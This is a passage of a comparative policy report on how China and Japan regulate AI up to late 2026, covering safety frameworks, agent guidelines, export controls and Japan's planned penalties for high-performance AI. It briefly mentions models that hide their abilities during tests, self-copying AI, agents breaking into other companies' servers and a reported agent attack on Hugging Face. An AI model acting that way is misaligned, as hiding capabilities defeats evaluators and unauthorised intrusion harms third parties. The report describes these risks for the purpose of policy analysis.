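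Domestic concerns gave officials reasons to pay attention to frontier risk. "Safe, reliable and controllable" was already a familiar slogan in technology policy when Chen Yixin, minister of state security, applied it to AI in a 2025 essay. *AI Safety in China #20* interprets the phrase as a possible sign of concern about loss of control. But the Chinese word for control can also mean control by the state or independence from foreign suppliers, so the slogan alone is weak evidence of that concern. In September 2026 Chen was more specific, writing that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure.

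At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect, and compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can safely accelerate. Ding is one of China's top seven leaders and oversees its science policy, according to *AI Safety in China #19*.

Chinese officials adopted much of the international description of frontier risk, but not the legal form. China therefore does not fit well with the hypothesis that countries share the need for frontier rules but borrow the legal form. Officials had seen the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations in European and American rules, and copied neither into the frameworks' grading criteria. The examples in version 3.0 come mostly from tests of American models, but China has its own reason for concern in the threat to Chinese networks.

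### What companies actually have to do

The Carnegie Endowment describes version 2.0 as non-binding but says it may preview technical standards and regulations. TC260 describes a similar purpose for version 3.0, which is meant to build consensus on how to prevent and manage AI risks. The wording could still reach companies through TC260's chatbot standards, but officials have so far put little of it into binding rules.

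| Instrument | What brings a company within it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | Developing, supplying or using AI | Voluntary guidance |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Developing or offering an agent | Official guidance |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | None, since the clause sets general policy | Law, but without new duties for developers |
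| Export registration and draft controls, October 2026 | Sending a listed technology abroad | Interim registration duty; bans and licences still in draft |

The guidelines on agents, which the CAC and other authorities issued in May 2026, are the most detailed attempt to turn concern about loss of control into practical measures. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. They also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from.

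An agent that deletes a company's files because it misinterpreted an instruction is out of control in this operational sense, even though it isn't trying to seize power. The guidelines cover such failures regardless of the model's size. TC260 took a similar approach in a 90-page report on agents. The report identified 11 threats and focused on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. It also recommended limiting agents' autonomy and giving people ways to interrupt them.

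The amended Cybersecurity Law has more formal authority but less content. Its AI clause took effect in January 2026 and commits the state to both developing AI and keeping it safe. *AI Safety in China #23* calls the clause mainly a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for developers and doesn't specifically address the use of AI in cyberattacks. It describes the amendment as part of a wider strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

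That strategy may be changing. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, said it would speed up work on an AI law, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported a similar promise of "comprehensive" legislation on 4 November, and noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. Two days later the legislature's standing committee ended a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica. The only decision on AI listed in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was to ratify the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body based in Shanghai.

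Legal scholars have also written several drafts of their own. A March 2024 draft proposed special duties for "critical AI", including foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. Chinese legislators have therefore had a domestic proposal for a frontier tier for more than two years. These drafts have no official status, and according to Geopolitechs, much of the academic debate has had little influence on policy. Local legislatures are also working on AI rules, which Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) presents as a trial run for later national rules on safety.

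The export controls come closer to regulating capability. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. They invited comments until 15 November and in the meantime introduced registration before export, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses it to find security flaws.

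In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said one reason for the controls was to keep AI "always" under human control. But the controls apply only when restricted technology leaves China. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's computers in Brazil, but not to let the same customer use it through an API, even for the same task. This distinction has some safety justification, because a company that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut a customer off.

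The treatment of open models is harder to justify on safety grounds. Publishing restricted AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public. Yet TC260 had warned a month earlier that users can strip the safeguards from open models. These provisions make more sense as support for China's open-source industry. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the controls as a move to keep strategically valuable tools from rivals, although the ministry denies aiming them at any country.

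China now has a binding registration duty that depends partly on what a technology can do. It does not require developers to test their strongest models, report incidents or delay releases inside China. Concordia AI's headlines for September and October 2026 cover the new framework, the export controls and experts' draft laws, but none mentions a domestic duty for the most capable models.

### Planning for escape, regulating content

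The Reuters report of September 2026 and Graylin's account of the July conference seem to disagree about the Chinese government's priorities. Reuters found that Chinese authorities take the possibility of AI escaping human oversight seriously enough to plan for it. It based this on the frameworks, the agent guidelines and a speech by President Xi Jinping, who told the Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control". Graylin found that regulators were still occupied mainly with information security and politically sensitive content. People close to the regulators told Graylin that this is what "safety" means in practice.

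Reuters and Graylin differ mostly because they used different kinds of evidence. Reuters relied on published guidance and speeches, while Graylin asked people what regulators and companies spend their time on. In effect, Graylin described China's hard law, such as the CAC's content tests, which a Chinese company must pass before it can launch a chatbot. Reuters described soft law, such as the passage on self-copying AI, which a company can ignore without any comparable consequence.

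Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers that its new model hides its abilities during tests and can break into well-protected networks. TC260's framework lists both problems and recommends precautions. The laboratory does not have to file the model if it is used only for research, and if the laboratory launches a public chatbot, the published tests do not cover either problem. The export rules might apply if the laboratory sends the model abroad.

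The division is not perfect, since Graylin also thought proposals based on loss of control were unlikely to gain traction with the authorities. Not everyone at the conference shared this judgement about officials' priorities. Triolo saw a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking about safety and quotes a leading researcher who said Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Graylin's contacts may have known the regulators' daily work better, whereas Triolo spent more time with the institutes that study frontier risk. Neither account reveals much about how the officials preparing the AI law weigh the two.

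Other evidence puts the official view in between. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the authorities began building a state-led benchmark aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Officials who hold that view can plan for loss of control and still consider it less urgent than the immediate problem of what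 chatbots tell the public.

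## Japan's reliance on existing laws and the 2025 AI Promotion Act

Up to mid-2026, each Japanese ministry applied its existing laws to AI in its own field, and the government issued voluntary guidance for everyone else. Japan had no equivalent of the EU's duties for suppliers or China's filing requirements. The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 created a central AI body, a national plan and a power to investigate and advise, but no penalties. Japan had, however, led the G7's 2023 work on a code for developers of the most advanced AI systems.

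### Existing laws, risk by risk

The expert panel report that led to the Act, the AI Strategy Council and AI Institutional Study Group's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), began with the laws Japan already had. It lists risks of AI beside the main laws that apply to them, as in the examples below.

| Risk | Example | Existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty products | A self-driving car injures someone | Vehicle safety, medical device and product liability laws |
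| Deepfakes | A fraudster imitates a celebrity's voice | Criminal law on fraud and defamation, platform law |
| Bias | An employer relies on unsuitable software to hire or dismiss staff | Labour, privacy and disability discrimination laws |
| Cyberattack | Someone writes a virus with generative AI | Criminal law on malware, law on unauthorised access |
| Harmful attachment | A user absorbed in talking to an AI dies by suicide | Basic Act on Suicide Prevention |
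| Loss of control | People cannot control an AI with human-level general ability | None |

Some of these laws work well without mentioning AI. The panel cites a case in which someone put celebrities' faces on performers in sexual videos, which fell under defamation and copyright law. It also cites one in which someone used generative AI to write a computer virus. Other laws fit the risks they are paired with less well. The suicide prevention act sets public policy on suicide but has no standards for chatbots, whereas China's companion rules specify when the provider must intervene.

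Privacy law applies to AI whenever a company handles personal data. In June 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission issued OpenAI a non-binding warning about its transparency and safeguards. *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* (Inoue and Kamata, 2025) reports that two years later the commission had issued no further public warnings to AI companies and taken no specific enforcement action. The commission was also considering looser consent rules for data used to compile statistics, a category broad enough to include AI development.

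Copyright law also favors developers. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act lets them train models on protected works without permission if the purpose is analysis and not enjoyment of the works themselves. Inoue and Kamata write that a developer loses this protection by fine-tuning a model to imitate a specific style. If an output closely resembles a work in the training data, the developer may have to prove that the model did not rely on that work. In an extreme case, a court could order the model destroyed, which is far harsher than anything in the AI Promotion Act.

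### A diagnostic tool and a credit check

Suppose a Tokyo company uses an American developer's general-purpose model to build software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. The health ministry is the main regulator under the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act, which sorts devices by risk. If the software falls in a high-risk class, the company cannot sell it until the health minister approves its design, method of use and performance on the basis of clinical trial data and other evidence.

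The examination follows the same principles whether or not a device contains AI, although there are published evaluation methods for AI devices. The doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis, according to the government AI Strategy Team's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (May 2024). A company that trains the tool on patient records must also comply with privacy law, which treats medical information as sensitive. An injured patient could sue under ordinary civil law or the Product Liability Act.

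This is stricter than the self-assessment the EU's 2021 draft allowed for a CV screener. But the ministry examines the finished tool, and the medical device law imposes no duties on the American developer merely for supplying the model. If a doctor pastes a scan into a general chatbot that nobody sells as a medical device, there is probably no product for the minister to approve. The Commission's 2021 draft had the same weakness.

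The law that applies to AI in lending depends on the type of credit. A credit card company can use AI to estimate how much a customer can afford to repay, but rules under the Installment Sales Act forbid methods likely to cause unfair discrimination. Those rules do not cover ordinary bank loans, which fall under banking law and the Financial Services Agency.

The AI Strategy Team saw little need to change such laws while AI only assisted human decisions, such as when employers screen video interviews with AI but have a person check every rejection. The team wrote that if AI began to replace human judgement, the government would have to consider new rules to reduce the risk. The case for relying on existing law is thus weaker for autonomous agents than for the tools the team examined.

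### Guidelines for everyone else

Companies outside these regulated fields can follow the AI Guidelines for Business, which Japan's communications and industry ministries published in April 2024 to replace three earlier sets of guidance. The guidelines cover developers, providers that build AI into products or services, and businesses that use it. They set ten common principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, and let companies decide how to meet them. In the preface to the latest version, *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), the ministries explain that detailed rules might hold back innovation and that legislation moves more slowly than the technology.

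The guidelines are soft law, but companies have practical reasons to follow them. Inoue and Kamata expect them to influence courts, public procurement and investors. Japan also has a long tradition of administrative guidance, in which officials steer companies through non-binding recommendations. According to KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, a summary of a review by Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama, voluntary guidelines can work as real constraints because of this tradition and companies' concern for their reputation.

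### What the AI Promotion Act does

Japan's parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The official English translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), defines AI as technology that artificially substitutes for human "cognition, inference and judgement", along with information systems that use it. This definition covers a simple credit-scoring program as well as the strongest language model. Nothing in the Act depends on computing power, capability or the size of the developer.

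Under the principles in Article 3, AI policy must fit existing law on science and digital policy, preserve Japan's ability to develop AI, make its industry more competitive, and connect basic research with practical use. Japan should also try to lead international cooperation. One principle, on risk, requires the government and others to take measures such as ensuring transparency, because misuse of AI could aid crime, leak personal data or infringe copyright.

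Only Article 7 puts substantial duties on companies. They should "endeavor" to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* likewise states that businesses "shall cooperate". Lawyers differ on how strong the duty to cooperate is. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls it a duty to make reasonable efforts, but the translation of the Act uses that softer wording only for the duty to adopt AI. The difference is small in practice because the Act has no penalty for breaking either duty.

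Article 16 requires the government to analyse cases in which the misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, consider countermeasures, and give companies guidance, advice and information. If a recruitment tool appeared to reject older applicants unfairly, officials could ask its supplier how it worked, advise changes and warn other employers. If the supplier refused to answer, officials would need powers under another law to search its offices, fine it or ban the tool.

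They might also name the company in public. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says Article 16 allows this, although the article does not mention naming companies. The panel had argued that writing a duty into law has some effect even without penalties. That is plausible for a Japanese company that depends on good relations with ministries, but less so for a small foreign developer with no office in Japan.

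Most of the Act concerns the government itself. The prime minister chairs an AI Strategic Headquarters that includes every cabinet minister. In December 2025 the headquarters issued guidelines under Article 13 on the appropriate development and use of AI, and the cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan, which the government must revise at least once a year. The draft AI budget for 2026 allotted 455.9 billion of its 502.7 billion yen to strengthening Japan's ability to develop AI and 1.1 billion to governance, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*.

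### Why Japan chose promotion

The government's main argument was that Japan used too little AI. The panel cited a survey in which 9.1% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. Among companies, the figure was 46.8% in Japan and about 84% in each of the other two countries. Private investment in AI was also low, with Japan ranking twelfth in the world, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

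Officials also hoped AI would make up for a shrinking workforce. Wang and Yokoyama argue that the urgent problem for Japan was what it stood to lose by not using AI, which makes its policy hard to compare with those of places where people already used AI widely.

In another survey the panel cited, 77% of Japanese respondents wanted AI regulation and only 13% thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share among 17 countries. The panel treated this anxiety as an obstacle to adoption. It concluded that the government should promote safety and transparency, but regulate only where it could not expect companies to act voluntarily. Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024) reported that the prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, then ordered officials to submit a bill quickly.

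The panel also worried that Japanese companies are so cautious about obeying the law that a new rule might lead them to delay research or services it did not prohibit. This argument is sound for vague rules that cover thousands of companies, but weaker for a rule limited to a few large developers, many of which already comply with similar rules abroad.

Business groups broadly agreed with the panel. In *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2025), the federation 新経済連盟, headed by Hiroshi Mikitani, supported a system that would encourage innovation and added that improving safety was urgent because many companies were too uneasy about AI to use it. The panel had also heard from Google, Microsoft and Meta in September 2024, which gave the large American developers a chance to influence it, but no frontier-model framing resulted.

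### The frontier law Japan considered first

A year before the panel reported, Japan had a detailed proposal for a frontier-model law, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024). In it, five members of a working group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party suggested in February 2024 that the government designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale. These developers would have had to test high-risk models, protect unpublished model parameters from theft, and report regularly to the government or another body such as the AI Safety Institute. Officials could have inspected their premises, and the draft provided for fines and criminal penalties.

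The draft took its form largely from abroad. A table in it pairs its seven duties with seven of the eight voluntary commitments that American developers made to the White House in 2023. The eighth, a promise to develop AI to help address society's greatest challenges, has no counterpart in the draft.

The reasons were more specific to Japan. Tonomura and colleagues described an emergency in which an American developer gives detailed information to American and European regulators first, because their laws require it, while Japan finds out late. They also feared that a company from a country outside the G7's code might offer a powerful model in Japan that the government knew nothing about. Dependence on foreign models thus gave Japan its own case for frontier rules, as predicted by the hypothesis that the need for such rules is general but their legal form is borrowed.

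In May the AI Strategy Team took up the idea more cautiously. It considered a law for developers of large general-purpose models that would set basic duties in statute and have officials and companies write the details together. It warned of regulatory capture because officials might not understand opaque AI systems, and proposed using more private expertise in enforcement. That could help officials understand the models but also make the officials more dependent on the industry.

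The 2025 panel left the proposal out, although three of the five people who wrote the February draft sat on the two bodies that wrote the panel's report. The panel noted that other countries set thresholds by computing power or number of users, but doubted that size was a good guide when smaller models were becoming highly capable. It left weapons and cyberattacks to the security ministries for further study. The panel had settled its draft on 26 December 2024, almost four weeks before President Trump repealed the American reporting rules, so the repeal cannot explain the omission. His election that November may still have made such rules look less likely to last.

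### A frontier code abroad

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima AI Process that May to discuss generative AI. By the end of the year, the process had produced guiding principles for everyone involved in advanced AI and a code of conduct for developers. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the code as a voluntary guide for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models. Japan then set up a group of countries that support the process, which had 49 members by May 2024.

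Japan had been proposing international AI principles since 2016, and the process began two months before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, so Japan's wish to lead did not come from the frontier debate. But the code of conduct for developers was not ready until that October, so the emphasis on the most advanced systems may well have come from the debate then under way in the G7.

Japan more clearly followed other countries in founding its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, after Britain and the United States had set up theirs. The panel traces the international work behind the institute to the Bletchley summit. The institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and has published two non-binding guides, one on evaluating AI systems and one on testing them from an attacker's point of view. Its director, Akiko Murakami, was deputy chair of the study group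 behind the 2025 report, so the group knew about frontier risk when it left out a frontier tier.

The code was voluntary, like Japan's domestic policy, so promoting it abroad was consistent with that policy. Japan's soft law, unlike its statutes, had a frontier category. The AI Guidelines for Business include a part on advanced AI systems, and a Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications outline lists the Hiroshima code among the matters for developers.

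An international code also suited Japan's position in the market. Foreign companies supply most of the generative AI used there, and the panel expected that making them comply with Japanese rules would be difficult. If other governments adopted similar standards, Japan would gain some protection without having to supervise those companies alone, and its own companies could sell abroad more easily. But as Tonomura and colleagues had pointed out, a foreign developer could prioritize regulators with legal powers in an emergency.

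By March 2026, 25 organisations had published reports on how they apply the code, nine of them Japanese companies. That is a large share for a country that its own government describes as "lagging behind in AI development and use". Many of the nine probably report more to show good practice than to respond to frontier risk.

### Results and criticism

Adoption has risen since the Act passed, though the Act may not be the cause. Wang and Yokoyama find that personal use of generative AI grew sharply and that trials within companies approached international levels, but small companies did not catch up with large ones in using AI regularly. They argue that promotion makes it cheaper to try AI but does not supply the money, technical staff and managerial authority needed to reorganise a business around it. The Cabinet Office (2026) also reported that AI use was accelerating rapidly, particularly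 in large enterprises. If promotion succeeds in raising adoption, low adoption becomes a weaker reason to avoid regulation.

Wang and Yokoyama's main criticism on safety is that voluntary compliance protects poorly against rare but severe events. A company that values its reputation will correct a biased product after officials complain, but advice given after a major cyberattack comes too late. Wang and Yokoyama also warn that a law built around promotion could make binding rules harder to add later.

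Their answer to the second problem is the yearly revision of the Basic Plan, which continued through a change of prime minister and lets the government change policy without amending the Act. Revising the plan can change priorities and budgets, but it cannot create fines or force a developer to hand over test results. In the second plan, of July 2026, the government went further and promised "active and continual" review of the system, including the Act itself, according to a newsletter by the law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026). Four months later the government outlined binding duties for developers of high-performance AI.

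## Japan's November 2026 outline of duties for high-performance AI

In November 2026 the Japanese government outlined a bill that would add the first penalties to the 2025 AI Promotion Act. Companies that offer high-performance AI services in Japan would have to take safety measures and report serious harm, and officials could order them to do more. For now, the Act applies unchanged. The government intends to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

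### From the Basic Plan to a draft bill

The first sign of the change was a draft revision of the Basic Plan, which the government released in June 2026, only six months after the first plan. The draft stressed the growing risk of cyberattacks using AI and proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. Officials had advanced models such as Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which relays a Jiji Press report. Japan therefore responded to Mythos by seeking help from companies like Anthropic before it considered regulating them.

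On 23 June, the business federation 新経済連盟 complained that the public had less than a week to comment on the draft, and asked for about a month. Six days later, seven members of the government's Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform published an opinion paper on regulation in the age of AI. They wanted faster reform, but wrote that it should include new or stronger rules where the risks required them. The second Basic Plan followed in July, with its promise to review the Act.

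In October the government set up a working group to discuss amending the Act, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). Its seven members are three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Joji Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs it. The group's founding paper cites growing concern that high-performance AI could seriously endanger people's lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour.

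At the first meeting, on 28 October, members discussed where the current law falls short. One member thought Article 16, which lets the government investigate AI and advise companies, worked in some areas but not in others. Another doubted that officials could use it to demand a report before anyone's rights had been infringed. Members also pointed out that sector laws mostly cover the use of AI, so nothing regulates the development and testing of models.

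On 9 November, at an international conference on AI security hosted by France, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to review the Act. Two days later the working group's secretariat presented a first draft, and the group heard from six companies, according to 日本時事新聞. The draft consisted of a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, official recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. On 18 November the group considered a fuller outline in writing instead of meeting. The outline of the bill itself followed on 27 November.

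### Penalties for refusing to cooperate

The 18 November outline would require a company to tell the government when its AI had caused serious harm, and to answer official requests for information. Officials could make these requests after serious harm had happened or when they feared it might, which would remove the doubt about Article 16.

Kyodo's account of the later outline, relayed by IT Home, gives examples of the safety measures. A model would have to refuse questions about how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The company would also have to prevent its AI from unexpectedly breaking into another company's servers. The first example concerns misuse, and the second concerns loss of control.

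Suppose many people in Japan use an American company's chatbot, and officials discover that it readily writes working attack code. Officials would first recommend changes and, if the company did nothing, order them. The company would face a penalty if it disobeyed the order, and could face one for failing to report, but the chatbot's failure alone would not be punishable. The working group called these penalties "indirect" because they punish a refusal to cooperate with the government rather than the way a company develops or uses AI.

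The wording of the 18 November outline was not quite settled. In 日本時事新聞's report, one passage would penalise companies for ignoring a recommendation, but a list of the bill's contents mentions only reporting duties and orders. Kyodo later reported that an order would come between the recommendation and the penalty, which suggests that officials chose the more lenient version.

Indirect penalties suit a company that will correct a fault once officials point it out. They offer less protection against fast or irreversible harm, because an attack may be over before officials have finished asking, recommending and ordering. At the first meeting, a member raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties when public safety was at stake, but the outline rejected direct penalties. Wang and Yokoyama's criticism of voluntary rules therefore still applies in part.

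The size of the penalties is uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies and up to a year in prison for individuals. Faisal also reports that officials could inspect a company's premises, punish false reports and publicly name companies that ignored a recommendation or an order. Kyodo's account gives no amount, nor does the longer Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News as *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), and the 18 November outline did not set one. Faisal's figures are plausible because they match the maximum penalties for defying an order under Japan's privacy law, but the final bill could differ.

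A fine of that size would mean little to OpenAI or Google. It is lower than California's $1 million maximum and far below the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover. Inspections and bad publicity would probably worry a large developer more, especially one that sells to cautious Japanese companies.

The outline also gives the AI Safety Institute a larger role. Under a 2025 plan from the Cabinet Office, the institute's model evaluations were to inform inquiries under Article 16. Faisal reports that the institute would now assess how capable a model is and whether its safeguards are adequate. Its findings could help decide which companies the law covers and which of them have done enough. But the 18 November outline did not specify how far the institute's role would grow. If the institute could not demand access to a model before release, it would have to test the public version much as any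 customer could.

### Powerful AI that people in Japan use

The secretariat divided AI into two classes by performance and its risks into two classes by type. It saw a strong need for new binding law only where high-performance AI posed particular risks. These risks were misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour that causes serious disruption. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with everything else.

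The bill would cover a service only if its AI were capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan used the service to a certain extent. The group wanted to consider excluding services whose design limits the danger, such as those built for one narrow purpose. The bill would apply to foreign services in the same way as Japanese ones.

The government has not set a number for either test. Members saw a comparison of the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations with the 10^26 in California and other American states. One said the computation needed for a given level of ability would keep falling, so the law would also need a measure of what models can do. Others warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. That is an argument for a simple number, even an imperfect one, because a company can count its training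 operations more easily than it can predict the result of an official test. A covered company would at least know that it had duties, because the government would designate each one based on its users and its models' performance, according to Faisal.

The Japanese outline gives duties only to companies that provide an AI service used in Japan, so it would probably not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. California's law also covers internal use. The omission is serious if the worry is loss of control, since an agent can break into other companies' computers while its developer is still testing it. It is easier to defend as a division of labour between governments, because the Japanese government has little ability to supervise laboratories in California.

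Models with openly published parameters raise a similar difficulty. A member asked what to do when nobody can identify a model's developer. Even a known developer may publish the files without offering a service. If a Japanese company then runs the model for its own customers, it might become the responsible provider, although it knows less about the model than the people who trained it.

Companies that build a provider's AI into their own products would mostly be exempt from the new duties. The group thought the original provider should make the AI safe, and urged caution about imposing the same duties on the provider's business customers. The European Commission's 2021 draft had done the reverse. According to Kyodo, people and companies that only use AI would not face the new penalties.

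### What stays with existing law

The working group said a single law covering all the risks of AI would be inappropriate. It also saw no need to change Japan's basic policy of promoting AI. Medical software, credit checks and unfair treatment of job applicants by a powerful model would therefore stay under the laws for those areas.

Separately, a government expert panel that first met on 24 November is considering how far AI may do work reserved for licensed professionals. It will also discuss who is responsible when an AI agent makes a contract, such as an order that exceeds its user's budget, according to 日本時事新聞. Japan has again chosen soft law for training data. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* describes non-binding draft rules that ask companies to explain how they collect data.

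Japan would thus keep its sectoral approach and add a small frontier tier. Anderljung and colleagues recommended a similar combination in 2023.

### What the developers asked for

The Cabinet Office invited three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary) and three American ones (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) to the meeting on 11 November. It asked how they saw the risks of AI, what they did about them and what rules they thought necessary. The papers from OpenAI and Sakana AI are confidential. Not having OpenAI's paper matters because Jiji Press thought officials had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind when they drafted the duties.

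Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions disagreed on some of the main points.

| Question | What companies asked for | Outline of 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules for frontier developers | Anthropic wanted them, with government oversight; Google warned against a rigid approach | Binding duties for high-performance AI |
| Duties before release | Google opposed them | A general duty to take safety measures |
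| Incident reports | Anthropic wanted a binding duty for serious incidents; Google wanted to limit any duty to cases such as serious harm that had actually occurred in Japan | Reports of serious harm, and answers to official requests |
| Regular risk reports | Anthropic proposed one every six months | Not listed |
| Companies covered | Google wanted safety standards for all, regardless of size, nationality or open release; SB Intuitions wanted rules that work equally wherever a provider is based | Japanese and foreign providers, if their AI is capable enough and used enough in Japan |
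| Trade secrets | SB Intuitions asked for limits on what companies must submit | Care with confidential information |
| Foreign rules | Anthropic wanted one evaluation and one report to count in several countries | Harmonise with foreign rules |

Anthropic thought voluntary action by developers was not enough. Its proposals would also have reduced its costs, since it already reports under other laws and wanted Japan to accept reports under the Hiroshima AI Process as well. Google accepted that Japan might require incident reports, but wanted them to fit the existing system for cyber incidents. SB Intuitions worried that Japanese developers would carry most of the burden if foreign services escaped the duties.

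The outline contains something for each of the companies, but the dates make it less certain that they shaped it. The secretariat's draft for the same meeting already contained the main duties and the penalties, so the hearing cannot have produced them. Two weeks earlier, members had already asked for rules that would be effective against foreign providers and for clarity about who was covered. The companies are more likely to have influenced the promises to respect trade secrets and avoid duplicate reports, although any ministry might have made these promises.

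Google's objection to duties before release is still relevant, because a company that must make its model refuse dangerous requests will presumably have to do much of that work before launch. But the outline does not require official approval or a published safety report at that point, so Google may have avoided the requirements it disliked most.

### Foreign rules and Japanese reasons

Some evidence suggests that Japan imported the idea. The outline cites the laws of California and the EU among the reasons for acting and aims to harmonise with foreign rules. Three of the working group's seven members, Keiji Tonomura, Jun Okada and Naoto Ikegai, had also helped write the unsuccessful February 2024 proposal for a frontier-model law. The proposal opened with a survey of foreign law, under a heading that presented Europe, the United States and China as all moving to regulate frontier models.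 The survey overstated how widespread the frontier approach was, because China's rules did not depend on capability.

These three members cannot fully explain the change, however, because they had also sat on the bodies that left out a frontier tier in 2025. Cabinet Office attendance records show that Miho Naganuma, the Keidanren representative, had too. Japan had the foreign examples and several of the same advisers in both years but reached different results. Still, the government chose the members of both groups, so it may have brought these people back in 2026 partly because it already wanted such a law.

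According to a Cabinet Office record, one speaker at the hearings before the 2025 Act argued the opposite. The speaker said that rules for particular uses were enough, and that regulating large generative models without agreed standards would hinder innovation. The Act largely followed that advice. By late 2026 the working group thought the danger had become concrete enough to justify an exception.

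Claude Mythos is the best-documented reason for the change. The model is American, but officials fear for Japanese networks, which can be attacked whether or not Japan has its own frontier developer. The timing also fits the view that governments respond to growing capabilities. Japan had known about the EU and American thresholds since 2023 but adopted no binding rules based on them until cyberattacks became a pressing concern. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents may also have contributed, since it resembles Kyodo's example of an AI that breaks into another company's servers.

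Japan's disappointing experience with its own law was also a reason for stronger powers, and it owed little to foreign campaigners or summits. In December 2024 the expert panel wanted legislation to secure developers' cooperation after a serious problem, according to The Japan Times (2024). The working group now reports that, under the Act that followed, some companies refused to help with Article 16 inquiries.

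The refusals justify a duty to answer, but they are weaker evidence for a frontier tier, because the outline does not name the companies or the inquiries. If a small maker of deepfake software refused to answer questions, the sensible response would be to penalize anyone who obstructs an inquiry, however weak their model. The case for limiting the duty to providers of high-performance AI has to rest on the fear of cyberattacks and weapons.

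Japan's position in the market probably made the decision easier. The new duties would fall mainly on the foreign companies that supply most of its generative AI, and SB Intuitions was asking the government to make sure that they did. France had more to lose in 2023 because it had Mistral to protect. But Japan's dependence on foreign companies also limits what it can do, since an order that led an American developer to withdraw its service would hurt the Japanese customers who rely on it. Kyodo, in a report relayed by IT Home, lists the protection of those users among the unresolved problems.

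The evidence so far best fits the view that Japan recognised the need for these duties for its own reasons and borrowed part of their legal form. The idea of special duties for the most capable AI came from abroad. The sequence of recommendation, order and penalty already appears in Japanese privacy law, and the condition that people in Japan use the service reflects the country's position as a customer. The compute threshold is the easiest foreign provision to copy, but the government has not yet copied it. It could still do so when it defines high performance, since it has promised clear criteria and rules that fit with those of other countries.

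## Singapore's sector supervision and voluntary testing

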